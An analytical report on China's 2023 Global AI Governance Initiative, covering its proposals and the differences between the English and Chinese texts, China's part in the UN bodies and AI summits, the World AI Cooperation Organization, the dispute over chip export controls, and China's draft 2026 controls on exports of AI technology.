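# China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative: what it says and what came of it

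## What the Initiative says and how it was announced

The Global AI Governance Initiative is a short statement by the Chinese government on how countries should develop, regulate and share artificial intelligence (AI). President Xi Jinping announced it in Beijing on 18 October 2023. It has a brief preamble and eleven proposals, which the consultancy Trivium China called "high-level principles" in *Can’t every AI superpower just get along?* (2023). China wrote it alone, and it is not binding. Commentators usually reduce it to three ideas: governments should make the rules for AI within the United Nations, no country should block another's access to the technology, and testing should become stricter as a system's risk rises. China followed it with a longer Action Plan in July 2025 and an intergovernmental body in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2026.

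### The launch and the legal status of the text

Xi announced the Initiative at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for the countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure and trade programme. His speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (Xi, 2023), listed eight steps that China would take. AI got two sentences under the fifth step, on science and technology, in which Xi said that China would put forward an initiative and offered exchanges and dialogue. He attached no sum or target to AI, though he did to other steps. Two state banks would each open a financing window of 350 billion yuan, and the step on green development included 100,000 training places for partner countries by 2030.

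The substance was in a separate document. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator and main AI regulator, published the Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). In *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives*, written for the Institute of Geoeconomics, political scientist Naoko Eto writes that the document is "short and lacks depth", but she took its release in English as a sign that Beijing wanted to reach foreign readers quickly.

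Five days after the speech, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, sent the text to the Secretary-General "for your reference". In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), he asked the Secretary-General to circulate it as a General Assembly document under five agenda items, whose subjects ranged from information technology for sustainable development to the convention that bans biological weapons. The UN issued it on 30 October as A/78/565. The document number does not mean that the Assembly endorsed the text, since the Assembly did not vote on it and no other country signed it.

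### Its place in Chinese diplomacy

*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs on the day of the speech, linked the Initiative to three broader programmes that Xi had already launched: the Global Development Initiative (2021), the Global Security Initiative (2022) and the Global Civilization Initiative (March 2023). Eto sees those three as an attempt to reshape the international order in economics, military affairs and values, and the AI initiative as extending that attempt to science and technology. She also points out that Xi announced all of them himself. By contrast, a Global Data Security Initiative that the foreign minister announced in 2020 got little mention afterwards. Even so, the AI initiative does not quite have the same status as the broader programmes. In 2026 Fudan University in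 Shanghai still listed it separately, after "the four Global Initiatives".

Much of the Initiative's content predated its launch. Three months earlier, at a UN Security Council briefing on AI on 18 July 2023, Zhang (2023), in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, set out five principles: ethics first, safety and controllability, fairness, openness, and peaceful use. The remarks outline most of the Initiative, often in blunter words. Zhang supported a "central coordinating role" for the UN and accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" to hold back the technology of others. He also wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", and said the world must ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur". The October text does not mention a stop button, machine killing or "a certain developed country".

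In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, an analysis from the weeks after the launch, Huang traces the complaint about obstruction further back, to a position paper on AI ethics that China submitted in Geneva in November 2022. Another step towards the Initiative, in Huang's account, was Xi's August 2023 proposal for an AI study group of the BRICS countries, a bloc of large emerging economies.

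### The eleven proposals

The Foreign Ministry describes the proposals as covering the development, security and governance of AI. It does not say which proposals belong to which area, and several would fit two.

On **development**, China first calls for a "people-centered approach", with human wellbeing as the goal and support for using AI in work on climate change and biodiversity. (The English text also makes "social security" a condition, but the Chinese phrase means the safety of society, not welfare payments.) It then says all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI, and calls for shared knowledge and open-source technology. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It also objects to countries using a monopoly on technology, or "unilateral coercive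 measures", to put up barriers and disrupt the supply chain that AI depends on. In diplomatic usage, "unilateral coercive measures" are sanctions and trade restrictions that one state imposes without UN authority. The text names no country, but export controls on computer chips are the obvious example.

On security, China proposes "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with "tiered and category-based management", so that higher-risk systems would face closer oversight. China also wants developers to make AI easier to explain and predict, improve the accuracy of their data and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Other proposals cover personal data, the use of AI tools to prevent AI risks, and misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. On military AI, China asks all countries, "especially major countries", for a "prudent and responsible attitude",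 but does not propose banning any weapon.

The Initiative also covers sovereignty, which falls between security and governance. It says that anyone supplying AI to another country should obey that country's laws, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another state's "social systems and social order". Huang notes that the July remarks had asked only for rules suited to national conditions, whereas the Initiative made national sovereignty a separate principle. That principle protects small countries from foreign companies and equally protects governments that want to control what their citizens read.

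On **governance** in the narrower sense, China calls for ethical review, clear lines of responsibility, and safeguards against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. It wants international rules to be developed gradually and by consensus, with "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", which would let any government decline a rule it disliked. In the final proposal, China calls for developing countries to have a stronger voice and receive assistance. It also supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI", the text's only mention of the United Nations.

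The Initiative supports only discussion of an international AI governance institution and does not describe the institution's powers, membership or relation to existing UN bodies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter issue published shortly after the launch, called the Initiative China's most comprehensive document so far on international AI governance, but said it was unclear what sort of institution China had in mind.

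### The Chinese wording

Two phrases that often stand in for the Initiative, "UN-centred governance" and "technology blockade", appear in neither language version. The first is closer to Zhang's July remarks than to the October text. The second sharpens a Chinese verb, 阻断, which means to cut off or interrupt. Both are fair as labels, provided nobody quotes them as China's words. The two official versions also differ from each other in places:

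| Subject | English version | Chinese version, literally |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back other countries' AI | "obstruct" | "maliciously obstruct" (恶意阻挠) |
| The AI supply chain | "disrupting" | "maliciously cutting off" (恶意阻断) |
| Supplying AI abroad | "strictly abide by their laws" | the same, plus "accept the jurisdiction" of those laws (接受他国法律管辖) |
| Manipulating opinion abroad | by "using AI technologies" | by using "an advantage in AI technology" (人工智能技术优势) |
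| International law | "respect" | "comply with" (遵守) |
| Sharing and open source | "call for" | "encourage" (鼓励) |
| Talks on a UN institution | "support" | "actively support" (积极支持) |

The largest difference comes from the word "maliciously", which the English version omits. In English, China appears to oppose any disruption of the supply chain, but in Chinese it opposes only malicious disruption. A government that restricts exports can always deny malice by saying it is acting for its own security. The United States says this about its chip controls, and the Chinese wording leaves China free to say the same.

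Huang also notes that the English version of the Initiative uses "security" where earlier Chinese statements used "safety". Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both. Huang suggests that the change could reflect a turn towards more practical policy concerns, but it is weak evidence for this, since the Chinese word did not change.

### What the text lacks

The Initiative has no signatories, dates, budget or body to carry it out, which is normal for a statement of principles. The gap in its testing proposal is more serious, because a system "based on AI risk levels" means little until someone defines the levels. China did not say how many levels there should be, how models would be assigned to them, who would do the testing, or what would happen to a model that failed.

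The text also does not mention catastrophic risk from advanced models. It comes closest in the preamble, which refers to "unpredictable risks", and in the line on human control. Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement of the first AI safety summit, which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as the newsletter Digital Watch reported. So China was willing to sign a shared document containing such language after leaving it out of its own. Xi addressed the subject later, calling in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control", meaning the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. The quotation is in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American AI safety institute, that collects Chinese statements favouring cooperation.

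### Timing and motive

The launch came within two weeks of several other government actions on AI and chips. On 17 October, the day before Xi spoke, the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that it was tightening the chip controls it had first imposed in October 2022. The new rules covered chips that had fallen below the old limits and required licences for sales to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. The bureau cited China's military modernisation as the reason. On 30 October the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies issued a joint statement on their own AI rules, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. The Bletchley Park summit opened on 1 November.

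Chinese officials linked the Initiative to American chip controls in general, though not to the rules of 17 October specifically. At a press briefing in Beijing on 24 November, Gao Lin, who headed the Cyberspace Administration's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed opposition to "malicious blockade" of the AI supply chain among China's proposals and asked, "if we cannot develop together, how can we govern together?" The transcript is in Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"*. The one-day gap between the American rules and Xi's speech does not prove any further connection, because China had been making the same complaint for almost a year and the Initiative's eleven proposals would have taken more than a day to draft.

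The link to Bletchley and the G7 is an inference. Huang calls the timing "striking" and thinks China was courting developing countries while pushing back against American restrictions. Eto believes Beijing treats rule-making as a competition and gains by standing apart from the industrialised countries. Both readings fit the choice of forum and the emphasis on developing countries. But neither the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson nor Gao tied the date to the summit. The Belt and Road Forum, which marked the programme's tenth anniversary, would explain the date equally well.

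### How to judge what followed

In early November 2023, Gao proposed four ways to put the Initiative into practice, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. He proposed using it as a guide for technical standards, making it part of international exchanges, holding research activities and discussions on it at major events, and promoting it on various platforms. Only the proposal on standards would change any rule, since the others largely involve discussing or promoting the Initiative.

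It therefore helps to grade follow-through, meaning what a government does after a pledge:

- **Repetition.** Officials restate the pledge in speeches and documents. China's vice minister of science and technology did this at Bletchley, where he cited the Initiative in his opening remarks.
- **Institution or rule.** The pledge takes a form that outlasts the speech, such as an organisation with members or a standard that companies can apply. The World AI Cooperation Organization belongs here.
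- **Changed conduct.** The government, or the companies under it, act differently from before, preferably at some cost to themselves.

A government can sign a pledge without carrying it out. Huang gives the example of a UNESCO declaration China signed in 2021, which called for an end to mass surveillance and would have banned China's own practices.

Among those who have judged China's record, Concordia AI needs an introduction, because it is also a participant. It is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance, as its staff member Ng explained in *AI Policy in China*, and it publishes a regular report on the state of AI safety in the country. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, attended the Bletchley summit. He also advises the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI event, and sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, according to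 GovAI's *Brian Tse*, a profile by a research organisation with which he is affiliated. Concordia AI hosted a safety forum at that conference in 2024, as it did again in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models together with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, as AI Frontiers reported in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

Few outsiders can match this access, so Concordia AI's account of who said what in Chinese policy is valuable. Its favourable verdicts on events it helped to organise need support from other sources. It does publish unwelcome findings. In May 2026, its newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that developers' safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

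## Governance through the United Nations, and China's part in the AI summits

Under UN-centred governance, governments make the rules for AI, and set up the institutions to apply them, within the United Nations, where each of the 193 member states has a seat. The Initiative went only as far as supporting talks on a UN institution, but Chinese officials soon took a firmer position. In March 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi named such an institution among China's goals for AI, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). In January 2025 Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the UN should play a central role in governing AI, as it had with nuclear and biological dangers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

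### Who gets a seat

Forums that compete with the UN differ in how they admit countries and companies. The AI summits are by invitation. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited China to Bletchley Park and had to defend the decision against his predecessor, Liz Truss. The G7 has a fixed membership, but its host can invite guests. At Évian in June 2026, France included five countries from outside the group and executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. In "multistakeholder" forums, companies, researchers and civil society groups take part alongside governments.

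Some of those multistakeholder forums belong to the UN itself, so preferring the UN does not settle how much power governments should have. Michael Caster of the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 argues that China favours the parts of the UN system that states control. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, he contrasts China's support for the state-led elements of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, with its lack of enthusiasm for the Internet Governance Forum.

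The case for governing AI through the UN is that it includes governments that would otherwise be left out. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2026). Most other governments will have to live with AI systems they had little part in building. They have a right to be heard at the UN, while at a summit or a G7 meeting that depends on the host.

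Universal membership also makes the UN slow. Almost three years passed between the Initiative and the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, and the second session is due in May 2027. The UN panel estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would double at least once, and perhaps twice, between the two sessions.

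Caster objects to the rules that such a forum would produce. He thinks China's talk of sovereignty and of each state's free choice amounts in practice to "deference to state control of information". The UN has not adopted a binding rule on AI that could test this claim. But there is some evidence that governments acting alone would set a different agenda from other groups. Before the Geneva session, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building (help for poorer countries to use and govern AI) first. Most other groups put safety first.

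The largest obstacle to governing AI through the UN is American opposition. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert central control over AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* compared his speech with a Chinese one, given at the same meeting, that called for a global consensus. A UN rule that the United States ignored would not constrain most of the world's advanced AI development, however many states had voted for it.

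### From Bletchley to New Delhi

China took part in the AI summits even though it preferred to work through the UN. Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening plenary at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, where he shared the stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. He called for stronger management of technological risks, human control of AI and a larger voice for developing countries. He also defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations have the right to develop and use the technology. Henshall (2023) reports in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* that Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a military affairs think tank, took the last remark as an allusion to American chip controls.

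Wu offered to contribute to an international mechanism with "broad participation", in the translation that Concordia AI quoted. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, used "universal participation" in its report, *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. Xinhua's wording is closer to UN-centred governance, since a summit can have broad participation without including every country. China then signed the Bletchley Declaration along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories promised to support an international network of research on the safety of the most advanced AI and to keep up an inclusive global dialogue.

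Accounts of the second day conflict. Britain held a smaller ministerial meeting for "like-minded" participants and did not list China among them. Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph, and Britain declined to explain China's absence. The next day Wu's ministry said that he had been there, The Japan Times reported. Both accounts could be true if Wu sat in on the meeting and Britain preferred not to publicize his presence. Either way, the episode helps China's argument for the UN, because a summit host can decide whom to acknowledge as well as whom to invite.

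In its first assessment of what followed the Initiative, published on 14 May 2024, Concordia AI found that China had announced no new project on the same scale. But it saw "important multilateral signals" in China's decisions to sign the Bletchley Declaration and to co-sponsor the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI. The United States had initiated that resolution, and the Assembly adopted it unanimously in March 2024. Concordia AI took these decisions, along with China's joint statement with France and its new dialogue with the United States, as signs of growing convergence among the major powers on AI safety.

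China's decision to co-sponsor the resolution is better evidence than its decision to sign the Bletchley declaration. If China had refused to sign at Bletchley, it would have been alone in staying out of a declaration that its main rivals had signed. More than 120 countries co-sponsored the resolution, but China could have voted for it without co-sponsoring it. Even so, the resolution is not binding, and co-sponsoring it required little of China.

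The convergence did not continue at the next summit, which opened in Seoul a week after the report. China's government signed neither the leaders' Seoul Declaration nor the ministers' statement, which 27 countries and the European Union supported. The ministers' statement went further than the Bletchley text because its signatories agreed to work on thresholds at which the risks of an AI system would become severe. Some Chinese companies signed separate commitments for developers, which did not bind the state.

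Xi sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, a member of the Communist Party's 24-person Politburo, to the Paris summit of February 2025 as his special representative. Concordia AI saw Zhang's rank as a significant step up from the vice minister China sent to Bletchley. Zhang cited the Initiative in his speech, and China was among more than 60 signatories of the final statement, which the United States and Britain did not sign. Concordia AI noted that the statement mainly promoted AI development, and that the summit produced no concrete safety protocols of the kind agreed at Bletchley and Seoul. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, China and the United States both endorsed the voluntary closing declaration.

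China's decisions on whether to sign have matched the content of the texts more closely than the type of forum. It accepted general language on safety at Bletchley and language on development in Paris and New Delhi, but did not join the more specific work on risk thresholds at Seoul. None of the texts it signed required it to change a law or accept inspection.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

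China has been more consistent at the UN. It later sponsored its own General Assembly resolution, on capacity building, and backed the two AI bodies that the Assembly created on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess evidence on the technology's risks, opportunities and effects, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for policy discussion. Xinhua reported that Iraq, speaking in the Assembly that day for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, asked for a fair and inclusive framework that respected sovereignty. A month later in New York, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu affirmed China's support for both bodies.

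The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. According to Tanner and colleagues, it was the first international meeting on AI to bring together every UN member along with companies, civil society and researchers. China has therefore supported a forum with a wider mix of participants than Caster's account of its preferences would suggest. The United States sent only a working-level adviser, who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption. The same week, at a summit organised by the UN's telecommunications agency, a Chinese government research institute invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating AI models.

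Neither body can make rules. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined even to recommend policies in its first report, because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The panel has a three-year mandate, and the Dialogue has permission to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. The UN now has a source of shared evidence and a place to talk, but not the governing institution envisaged in the Initiative, and no government has yet persuaded the others to create one.

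On 23 July 2026, Brookings held a discussion of the summer's meetings under rules that keep speakers anonymous. Several participants considered the Geneva meeting a modest success, and some thought it was the first real chance for governments in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, to shape AI governance. Others found the debate abstract. One speaker thought the UN could best serve by coordinating institutions that already exist. That is a smaller role than China has asked for the UN to have, but it would leave room for the organisation China was founding in Shanghai that month.

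### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in July 2025. That autumn Xi told Asia-Pacific leaders that it would promote joint work on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI's development "beneficial, safe and fair".

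WAICO's description as "independent" is hard to reconcile with China's principle of governance through the UN. China proposed the organization itself, recruited its members and provided its headquarters, rather than waiting for UN talks to produce an institution. A reference to the UN Charter does not make WAICO a UN body. In September 2025, Ma responded that WAICO could complement the UN's panel and Dialogue.

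Ten African and twelve Asian countries signed in July, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). With China, that makes 29. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) places all the founders in the Global South, though the term fits Russia and Serbia only loosely. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing planned to expand the organisation greatly.

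A signature on such an agreement usually signals intent, and ratification makes it binding. The Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement in a one-sentence decision on 6 November 2026. Three days later, the business news outlet Yicai reported, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it and would keep working to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building. In late 2026 WAICO had members, a seat and one known ratification, but it was not yet in operation.

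António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. He called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence weakens the charge that WAICO is a rival to the UN, since he would have had good reason to stay away from a rival. His praise is weaker evidence, because guests at a founding ceremony are expected to be gracious. In the same speech he said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", a standard WAICO does not yet meet, though China says it welcomes more members.

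Chinese institutions have been warmer about WAICO. Fudan University's AI governance centre in Shanghai republished *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026), an article by CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel. The article presents WAICO as a response to the Global South and an important milestone in the history of AI. Xi had used almost the same words at the opening ceremony, so the article is better evidence of the official line than of WAICO's merits. Tsinghua CISS (2026), a security studies centre in Beijing, claimed more specifically that WAICO strengthens the representation of Global South countries. That is plausible for the members, but it depends on how the organisation makes decisions.

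Foreign analysts disagree about what WAICO is for. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees it as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the conference, she wrote that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies had not been particularly successful. She thought this offer was more attractive than most because many countries cannot afford the best American models, but she wanted to see a broader range of members before she believed in it. The countries that joined at the end of July included no Western governments.

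Caster thinks WAICO could matter without replacing existing institutions. By training officials, convening governments and setting technical standards, it could make Chinese approaches look normal, and its members could then promote them in more influential forums. He points to Serbia, a European state, as a warning to the EU. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, doubts that rule-making is the right place to start. She sees WAICO mostly as a way to group together the AI cooperation China already conducts with individual countries, and notes that little is known about its funding or how it will work. But she expects it to give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN.

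Participants in the Brookings discussion were blunter, calling it "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They were right that no Western country had joined. They also said that it had few African participants, but ten of the 29 signatories are African. Their claim that China has delivered more capacity building through openly released models than through diplomacy is harder to dismiss, since people can already download the models and WAICO has yet to start work.

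Blablová's reading fits the evidence best so far. In November, Guo spoke of cooperation and capacity building, not rules, and an organisation that trained officials would not reduce the UN's role. WAICO would conflict with China's principle if it began to issue the governance rules and technical standards that Xi mentioned in 2025, because most UN members would have had no part in writing them.

### Direct talks with the United States

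China has also dealt with the United States directly, outside the UN. The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Xi and President Biden affirmed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No treaty or means of verification backed their statement, but it was more specific than anything China had accepted at the AI summits because it concerned one decision and one kind of weapon.

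The official dialogue then lapsed. When Xi met President Trump in South Korea in the autumn of 2025, he said the two countries had good prospects for cooperation on AI, but the American side did not acknowledge that the subject had come up. Concordia AI thought Xi might want to revive the talks, which had not been held since May 2024. In July 2026, Xiaomeng Lu of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in DigiChina's collection that a bilateral AI dialogue was "still taking shape". She thought Xi's growing attention to AI safety created an opening for it, but she was unsure whether his words would lead to action.

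Such talks need not undermine the UN. In 2023, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Henshall that Washington and Moscow had cooperated on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite their hostility. Almost every country later joined that treaty. Drexel was less hopeful, because American diplomats complained that China put its wider rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate change.

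The participants at Brookings took a similar view to Trager's. They expected little of substance from the General Assembly that autumn unless the two powers first cooperated on particular problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving openly released models. If they are right, UN-centred governance depends on the two powers reaching an understanding, which the other 191 members cannot do for them. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that every state has an equal place, but China has kept both channels open, as if it accepted that dependence.

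## Opposition to technology blockades, and help for developing countries

In the Initiative, China combined five claims about access to AI: countries should have an equal right to develop it, they should not form exclusive groups, they should not use the supply chain to coerce others, technology should be shared openly, and poorer countries should receive aid.

A government can accept some of these claims and reject others. The first three mostly require governments to leave each other alone, while sharing and aid require them to act, usually at some expense. The United States has supported aid at the UN while restricting chip exports. China gives technology away but now also wants a say in which technology leaves the country. The label "technology blockade" covers only the complaints about groups and supply, both of which centre on chips.

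### The dispute over chips

Chinese officials have not set out their case as a formal argument, but their statements since 2023 amount to one:

1. AI brings economic and social gains, and every country has the same right to pursue them.
2. Advanced AI depends on specialised chips, and a few countries control the supply.
3. A government that withholds those chips therefore keeps other countries from exercising their right.
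4. National security does not excuse this, because governments stretch the idea of security to cover ordinary trade.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi made the fourth point in July 2026 to visiting members of the European Parliament. He asked China and Europe to avoid "overstretching the concept of security", according to Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026).

The American case also starts from the second premise, since export controls can work only where supply is concentrated. A chip that trains a medical model can also train a tool for attacking computer networks, and the seller cannot tell how it will be used. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* adds that the Chinese military uses models from Chinese developers, who evade the controls by smuggling chips and using data centres overseas. If that is right, exempting civilian buyers would in practice exempt the military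 too.

The two governments agree that the chips matter but disagree over whether the United States can keep them from the Chinese military without keeping them from everyone else. Inside China it cannot, because the controls also apply to companies and universities that do no military work. China's case is weaker when it speaks for other countries. The chip rules apply to Chinese companies abroad, but for most developing countries the more immediate obstacle is price. The controls may still hurt these countries indirectly, by leaving Chinese companies with less computing power to sell.

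"Blockade" is also a strong word for controls with this many gaps. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that China lawfully buys large volumes of advanced AI chips and gets round the controls by renting computing power through the cloud. CNAS noted that the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim rule on such remote access on 16 November 2026. The controls do have an effect, though. Two journalists toured Chinese labs in May, and almost every researcher they met complained of too little computing power. Lawfare took this as evidence that the controls are "biting". In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Alvin Wang Graylin called the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis". One of the drawbacks he listed was the time engineers spend adapting models to Chinese chips.

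Some of the shortage is now China's own choice. The United States loosened its chip controls in late 2025, as Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission, while China has taken what Trivium China calls a "hard line" on imports from Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips. China may have good reasons to support its own chipmakers, but it cannot blame foreign controls for all of the shortage.

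### What China has delivered

China began its aid effort at the UN, where the General Assembly passed a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity building in July 2024. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. The resolution supported technology sharing, training data in more languages and safeguards against malicious use, according to Concordia AI's review of that year. China's ambassador described it as complementary to the American resolution of March and praised the United States' "positive role". Aid was evidently the easiest of the five claims to agree on, partly because signing didn't require any government to spend money.

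In September 2024 Wang presented China's AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at the UN's Summit of the Future. In December China and Zambia started a Group of Friends for AI capacity building, an informal circle of UN member states that promote the cause. Concordia AI found public details of the group's plans "sparse". China has also run workshops for foreign officials, which spread knowledge of Chinese practice but don't give their countries more computing power.

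The promises became somewhat more specific in July 2026. China offered developing countries 5,000 specialised AI training places, which Tsinghua CISS discussed as one of the conference outcomes. Others can check that number, though it is a twentieth of the places Xi offered for green development in 2023. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, and other departments also issued a cooperation plan. It covers eight areas, including data, access to computing power, open-source development and digital talent, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). In the same month, the commission published ten case studies of Chinese cooperation abroad. These are better evidence of activity than the plan, but the commission chose them itself.

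Chinese companies have probably done more than any of these programmes. Many release "open-weight" models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and adapt the models. Full open source would also include the training data and code, so Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* treats openness as a matter of degree. The participants in the Brookings discussion were referring to these releases when they said that open models had done more than diplomacy.

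Premier Li Qiang told the 2025 World AI Conference that AI should be an international public good, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. Downloaded model weights come close, because copying them costs almost nothing and the developer cannot take a copy back. Lohn said that even large American companies use Chinese models because they can run them on their own servers and keep sensitive data away from outside providers. However, the computing power needed to run a large model is not a public good, and poor countries have the least of it.

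It is also doubtful how much credit the Chinese state deserves. Companies release models openly to attract investors and talent, and because a shortage of chips makes it hard to serve users while training the next model, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*. American chip controls may therefore have encouraged the openness that China presents as its alternative to them. The state also benefits from the releases. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes them as a way to carry Chinese technical standards to the Global South and build demand for Chinese chips. Schaefer wrote in DigiChina's collection that they offer a rare chance to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", meaning China's chips, models and services.

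A country can benefit from a free model while becoming dependent on its maker. It depends less on the maker than it would with a rented service, because the model keeps working if relations worsen, but the next version may not be free. Tanner and colleagues report that participants at Brookings already saw commercial pressure moving Chinese companies towards a more mixed approach, with staged releases.

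### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed to restrict exports of AI technology itself. Its commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's list of controlled technologies, adding 40 items, of which 23 concern AI and the rest solar power and biomedicine. The list has two grades: exporters may not sell a prohibited technology abroad at all, and need a licence for a restricted one. The Ministry of Commerce explained the AI rules in a published interview, and Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, gave further details. Together they show this scheme:

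| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ban | AI that writes and mutates malicious code; core technology of models trained on sensitive national data; agents built for defence or critical infrastructure |
| Licence | AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities; models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities |
| Automatic licence | Open-source release; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad; joint research using foreign resources; work on international standards |
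| No control | Use through websites, apps or programming interfaces; lightweight versions on users' own devices; technology already in the public domain |

The 2-trillion-parameter threshold would cover some of China's leading models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max. The consultation closed on 15 November. Only a requirement to register certain transfers took effect immediately, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, reported that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

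Concordia AI (2026) summed up the controls as "not the end of open weight", and the automatic licences and two quick registrations support that reading. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke agreed that Beijing was not shutting off the supply, but thought it was making clear that it could. She is right too, because officials who grant licences automatically this year can stop next year. Reuters reported in July that officials had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about going further, by limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

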